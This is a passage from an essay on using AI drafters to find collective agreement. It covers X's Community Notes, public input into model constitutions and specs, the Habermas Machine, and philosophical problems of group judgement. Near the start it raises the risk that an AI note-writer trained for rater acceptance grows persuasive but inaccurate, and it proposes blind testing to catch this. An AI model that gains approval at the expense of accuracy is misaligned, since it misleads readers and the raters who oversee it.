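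Besides the bland style described earlier, Li and colleagues warn of persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. They suggest rewarding notes that take a new approach as well as those likely to score well, and giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note. The first suggestion addresses blandness, but a note that takes a new approach can be just as misleading. The second comes closer to addressing misleading notes because it makes mistakes easier to find.

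Some evidence suggests that acceptance and accuracy went together on X before AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. But the people who wrote those notes had not trained on millions of ratings, and the link between acceptance and accuracy can weaken once a drafter optimises for acceptance alone. Li and Bakker found that only 1.1% of their AI writer's notes were rated "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI notes may have been better or just less provocative, but they also received fewer ratings, which makes any verdict less likely.

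X could test for the problem by having fact-checkers grade random samples of notes the drafter wrote before and after training, without knowing which are which. If contributors accept more of the later notes but the fact-checkers find more errors in them, training has made the drafter better at gaining acceptance but less accurate.

### Accepted statements as rules

A written rule has an advantage over a reward because people can read it and object to it. Four projects have tried to obtain such rules from the public. Konya and colleagues ran their collective dialogues in 2023. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, carried out the work reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) built a "moral graph" for *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* The most recent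 project is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

| Project | Participants | What they judged | What decided the rules | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective dialogues | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per topic | Other people's answers, then the draft policy | High agreement in every demographic group, then the organisers' choice and revisions | None reported |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Short statements on Polis | Support across opinion groups, then editing by the researchers | A test model with less social bias |
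| Moral graph | 500 Americans | Descriptions of their own values, and which of two values was wiser | Which values people judged wiser than others | None in the study |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four possible answers to each prompt | OpenAI's internal review | Changes to the document that guides its models |

The collective dialogues produced the clearest public verdict, because people voted on the finished policies. In the least favourable demographic group, between 70 and 75% supported them. Even on vaccines, at least 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans were in favour. A run took two weeks and cost around $10,000. But the participants voted on guidelines without seeing how a model would apply them. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a policy ready for use would need tighter definitions, and whoever writes those could change what the public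 approved. Their method also offers no way to choose a policy when there is no consensus but a developer still needs one.

Collective Constitutional AI went further and used participants' statements to train a model. Anthropic already used a "constitution", a list of principles by which a model criticises and revises its own answers during training. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers kept the statements that had support in both opinion groups that Polis found, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles. They left out statements that put individual liberty above the common good, or the reverse, because these divided the groups.

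Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias than the second on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did about as well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. This is good evidence that the source of the rules can affect a model's behaviour. But the results came from standard tests and hired raters, so they don't show whether the people who accepted the principles would have endorsed the model's answers. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

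The moral graph records something closer to endorsement. A chatbot interviewed each participant about a difficult case, such as how an AI should advise a girl considering an abortion, and drafted a short description of the value behind their answer, which the participant could correct before approving. Other participants then read a story about someone who moved from one value to another and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each such judgement is an arrow in the graph, and the values that many arrows point to rank highest.

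At the end, 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not come first. Calling a result fair despite losing shows more agreement than a majority vote requires. But a language model drafted both the descriptions and the stories, and people often approve AI versions of their own opinions that give readers a different impression. Klingefjord and colleagues could have tested for this by showing some participants a subtly altered description, as in the choice-blindness experiments.

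### From preferred answers to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI asked participants to rank four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, and to explain their rankings. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

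The 80% agreement may overstate how well the document matches public opinion. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the rules, so the model's rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. Having the model rank the responses without the document would help show how much of the agreement came from the training.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed rules, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. One adopted change clarifies that the company's models may write political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. Many wanted erotica for consenting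 adults too, which OpenAI postponed.

The refusal is defensible, because someone who ranks a single answer cannot see what happens when a model writes a million tailored messages. But it makes the public's role advisory. The participants also never voted on the final wording, so nobody knows whether they would recognise it as theirs. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to record people's reasons more directly. They used criteria for judging answers to each prompt, which the same participants had rated from −10 to 10 and in many cases written. After cleaning, they had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. They also made a short version with up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt.

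The researchers checked the criteria by having 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the group. The criteria therefore describe the group's preferences much better than those of its individual members, as expected when members disagree.

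Shortening the list removes some of that disagreement. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion that the answer should stick to those advantages and another that it should assess the effects on gender equality. Both had positive average ratings, although when a participant added a criterion, only that person rated it. The short list keeps only the criterion about gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they offer the scores as a way to diagnose models, not as a training reward. A developer who did train on the short list would reward the model for bringing up gender equality, and the list would not show that anyone had wanted the answer to keep to the question.

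## When shared acceptance is a group's own conclusion

A short list of popular criteria can pass for the view of everyone who took part, and so can a camera policy that four residents out of five accept. Calling either one the group's own conclusion relies on an argument with five premises:

1. The validators stand for the group.
2. They understood the statement and meant their acceptance.
3. They accepted it for reasons they would still hold on reflection.
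4. Another reasonable draft, or another order of drafts, would not have led somewhere else.
5. The statements the group has accepted fit together.

No real procedure meets all five perfectly, and elections would fail some too. Each failure limits what organisers can claim in a different way, and some failures are easier to repair than others.

### Who accepted, and for what reasons

The first premise is doubtful wherever people choose whether to take part. According to Revel and Pénigaud, typically only 8 to 13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept. Organisers can select volunteers who match the town in age and income, but all of them were still willing to give up their weekends.

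AI drafting might help by letting everyone take part. Tessler and colleagues sketch a procedure for 1,000 residents, who would start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. But if six out of ten were enough at every stage, 216 residents (6 × 6 × 6) could pass a statement that the other 784 reject. Asking all 1,000 to vote on the final text would prevent this.

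Shao concludes that AI agents are poor proxies for how far a human group agrees. *Beyond majority common ground in human and AI decision systems*, a thesis from the MIT Media Lab, describes software that rewrites policies to raise agreement among simulated groups. The thesis treats the increase as a way to screen proposals, not as a forecast of how the public would respond.

The second premise would be too demanding if people had to personally endorse every statement they accept. Tessler and colleagues use a looser idea from linguistics, where "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. Dan can accept 14 days as the town's position while privately preferring seven. His acceptance is enough, provided he knows what he is agreeing to and the council doesn't report it as his own preference.

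But people have to understand the text. If a statement is as vague as "use cameras responsibly", the council could check Asha and Edith's understanding by asking them whether it allows a camera outside Asha's shop.

Reflection, which the third premise requires, might move people's views further apart. Someone is in reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases to each other until the two fit together. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) modelled a community in which everyone was sure to reach such a state. They found it surprisingly difficult to get the community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

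This result is less damaging than it looks, because people can accept the same text for different reasons. Bill likes the second camera draft because it covers the car park, and Dan likes it because it limits recordings. The premise requires only that each would keep his own reason after thinking it over.

Besides testing for conformity, organisers can prompt people to reflect, as Li and colleagues did with their chatbot. The prompts must not push people towards agreement.

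The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. The final text can depend on the first draft and on the order of votes, and even the same votes can produce different winners depending on how they are counted. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters: four rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Option a wins if only first places count, but if a first place is worth two points and a second place one, b wins by nine points to eight. Both ways of counting are reasonable. They conclude that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to find it.

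Often, however, only part of the result depends on the procedure. The council could run the loop several times, with different first drafts and drafters, and see which clauses appear every time. Suppose every run ends with cameras in the car park and a limit on how long recordings are kept, but the limit is 14 days in one run and 30 in another. The residents have then agreed on having a limit, but its length depends on the procedure. The council could report that residents want a limit and put its length to a separate vote.

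Somebody also has to choose the question. Palomo Hernández (2025) points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a language model wrote the questions for the Habermas Machine experiments, based on the researchers' examples. The researchers then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. One of their examples asked whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", which suggests that those taxes have already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that participants could supply the questions instead. Human assemblies have the same weakness because their sponsors have usually framed the questions already, as Revel and Pénigaud note.

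### Accepted statements that contradict each other

A group of consistent people can accept inconsistent statements. Suppose Asha, Bill and Dan vote on two claims:

- P: Cameras in the square would reduce break-ins.
- Q: The town can afford cameras in the square.

Asha accepts both P and Q. Bill accepts only P, because he thinks the town is short of money. Dan accepts only Q, because he doubts that cameras work.

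| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bill | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Dan | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

A majority accepts that cameras would work, and a majority accepts that the town can afford them, but a majority rejects the claim that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List give a version about the climate in 2050. Two of three experts accept that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, and two accept that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, but two reject the claim that it will be ice-free.

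A validation loop can run into this problem whenever people judge statements one at a time. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI, for example, voted on short statements separately, so support for each principle did not guarantee support for the whole set. Asking people to accept or reject a complete text, as the council did with its camera drafts, prevents the problem within that text. But a later statement about the budget may still contradict the one about cameras.

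The council has at least three ways out:

- It can vote on P and Q and infer the rest. It then accepts "P and Q", although two of the three members reject it.
- It can vote only on "P and Q", which fails. It then has no agreed reason for the decision, because a majority accepts each half.
- It can require more than two thirds for any verdict, including the verdict "not both". If P, Q and "not both" all passed, less than a third of the group would oppose each one. At least one person would then have to accept all three, which no consistent person can do.

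The third option rules out the contradiction, but it often leaves the group without a view. In the example, P, Q and "not both" each have exactly two-thirds support, so none passes.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of counting avoids this kind of choice. For statements connected like these, no rule can meet four conditions at once: allow any consistent individual views, treat all members alike, decide every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone, and always return complete and consistent verdicts. The first two options above don't decide every statement by its own votes, and the third can leave some statements undecided.

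### Three accounts of group acceptance

The best solution depends partly on what it means for a group to accept something. On the simplest account, a group accepts a statement when enough of its members do. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes a sceptical tradition that fits this account, in which groups have no agency beyond the combined agency of their members. The account has the advantage of matching what validation loops measure, but it would leave the three residents, as a group, accepting both halves of a claim they reject. The council could hardly base a decision on that.

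In *On Social Facts* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues instead that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body. Roughly, they become jointly committed when each member openly expresses a readiness to be committed and everyone knows that the others have done so. After that, nobody can withdraw alone, and the others may object if a member speaks against the group's view without making clear that the opinion is personal. The members need not privately believe what the group believes.

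On this account, private ratings are not enough for a joint commitment, because all five residents could give the second camera draft a 7 without taking on any obligation to one another. A joint commitment might arise if they agreed in advance to treat any text with four acceptances as the town's position, and the council then announced the result to everyone. Arguably, even Edith would then be committed, despite her rating of 2. But people can jointly commit to a badly drafted text for poor reasons, so a joint commitment would not show that the second, third or fourth premise holds.

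List and Pettit expect more of a group. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms judgements and goals, keeps them reasonably consistent over time and acts on them. Staying consistent sometimes means overruling a majority of its members on a statement. After seeing the table, Asha, Bill and Dan could discuss whether to give up P, give up Q or accept both. Whatever they chose would be the group's judgement, even if it didn't match the majority's private view on every line.

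Revel and Pénigaud draw on this account to argue that AI-facilitated judgements are collective without being the judgements of a collective agent. Members of a citizens' assembly get to know one another and take responsibility for their proposals, but people who each write to a language model do not form a group in this sense. A group agent must also be able to answer for what it has said. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any text, but nobody can hold it to that justification later.

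Their argument is convincing when applied to five strangers who spend an hour on a website, but weaker when applied to a union or a school board. Such a group has members who know one another, minutes of its past decisions, and officers who are responsible for those decisions. If it checks each new statement against its earlier ones and sends any conflict back to its members, the result can be the group's own judgement even though software wrote the draft.

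### Agreement without argument

Critics of the Habermas Machine think it leaves out dialogue between participants, which they consider more basic than consistency. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) describes it as "deliberation without citizens" because participants never answer one another. The paper argues that when some participants change position, they do so because an algorithm has calculated what people will find acceptable, not because they have exchanged arguments.

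Oleart and Palomo Hernández also think the designers misread Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher they named the machine after. The designers cite him for the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The two critics say Habermas treats an orientation towards agreement as a precondition for argument, not as the result that argument should produce. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also doubts the nature of the agreement and its moral inclusivity. In Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns of an "illusion of consensus", because the researchers did not measure whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents.

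The criticism is partly too strong, because the AI does carry reasons from one person to another. When Dan objects that the first camera draft sets no limit on recordings, the AI turns his objection into a clause that Asha reads. But she sees only the clause, so she may never learn that he is worried about the police, and she cannot tell him that a short limit might hinder an investigation. If a neighbour later asks her why the limit is 14 days, she may not know.

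Palomo Hernández adds that the design leaves no room for a deliberation to end without agreement. The machine does return a winning statement every time, as elections return a winner, but participants also rated how much they agreed with it, so a statement that pleased nobody would have received low ratings. However, these ratings appear in the researchers' data, not in the statement itself.

Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, see an advantage in privacy, arguing that people may say what they really think when nobody else is watching. In surveys after the sessions, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had affected the outcome. The designers also accept part of the criticism, writing that digital mediation may fail to build trust and that, without trust, a policy with support on paper may fail in practice.

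They reply that endorsement can mean accepting an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, without fully agreeing with its content. They add that a group statement could include both points of agreement and points of disagreement.

This is a good defence of the endorsements, but it limits what organisers can say about them. If Edith accepted the second camera draft because she thought the process was fair, the council could report that she accepts the outcome, but not that she now supports cameras. Yet the statements in the 2024 experiments took the form "We believe", which would misrepresent someone in her position.

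Organisers could address more of the criticism by circulating the written objections anonymously and letting people reply to them before the next draft, much as Delphi panels do. This would take longer and bring back some social pressure, but Asha and Dan would have argued about the 14 days.

### Whether the result should bind anyone

Revel and Pénigaud think the outputs of such systems should work like a compass, showing a community possible directions without fixing its route. They contrast this with Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who should run the country.

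They give several reasons for not making the outputs binding. Anyone can understand how votes are counted, but nobody can easily see how a language model weighed a thousand paragraphs, and people cannot give informed consent to rules they don't understand. Citizens also cannot hold a language model responsible for a decision the way they can an official. People may stop questioning a system that they believe knows better than they do. And if a text counted as the true will of the people, those in power could silence opponents in the name of a will that the opponents supposedly share.

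The results arguably deserve more weight than this. Election results also depend on procedure, and a vote records much less of what a person thinks than a paragraph does. Purely advisory results are also easy to exploit. Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who observed some of the European Union's citizens' panels, cite the criticism that institutions sometimes use such panels to make their own decisions look democratic. They propose strengthening parties, unions and social movements. But a promise to act on the results would also make it harder for a council to publish the statements it likes and ignore the rest.

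X already applies its acceptance rule directly, since a note that reaches helpful status appears without an editor's approval. This is easier to defend than a binding camera policy, because outsiders can download the ratings and check the calculation, and a published note can lose its status if later ratings are worse. Tessler and colleagues say their system's outputs are proposals for people to approve or reject, and suggest neighbourhood associations and university governance as practical early uses. Decisions there are often easier to reverse than national laws, so a mistake would usually do less harm.

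A final vote would answer several of the objections to binding use. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* requires people to ratify the final text and gives them a veto. The authority would then come from a count that everyone can check, and the drafter would be more like a clerk who prepares a bill. If the only choice were yes or no, the drafter would still control what people vote on, so the council should put at least one text from the plan's opponents on the same ballot. For a decision that affects a whole town, such a vote seems a better basis for binding force than acceptance during drafting and revision.

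### Reporting disagreement as a result

If the only options are to accept a text or redraft it, organisers will tend to treat disagreement as unfinished work. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists more outcomes: consensus, compromise, acquiescence to difference, and disagreement that remains after deliberation. It also raises the question of whether participants recognise the outcome as legitimate. A council could therefore let residents choose which of these outcomes describes theirs, instead of inferring consensus from the number of acceptances.

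Some disagreements remain even after a useful discussion. *The urban right to AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 people rated 20 images of public space on four criteria, first alone and then in groups. Agreement rose on all four criteria but was consistently higher on how attractive a place looked than on how inclusive it was. The paper recommends explicitly recording the remaining disagreement instead of treating it as an error.

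*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* builds this into the draft by requiring every candidate statement to include at least one minority criticism and a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. Organisers could also publish the spread of opinions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites a 2025 study in which showing people accurate pictures of that spread increased agreement across party lines and willingness to act together. People may have discovered that they agreed more than they thought, but some may have moved towards the majority once they could see it. It would be safer to collect everyone's final ratings before publishing the spread.

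For the cameras, the council's report might read:

"After three rounds, four of five residents accept cameras in the market square and the car park. All our drafts led to a time limit on recordings, but its length depended on which draft came first. One resident rejects any filming of public streets because people behave differently when someone is watching, and no draft has answered this objection."

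Residents should check this report as they would any other draft. Edith is the best judge of whether the sentence about her objection is right, so the others should not be able to remove it by vote.
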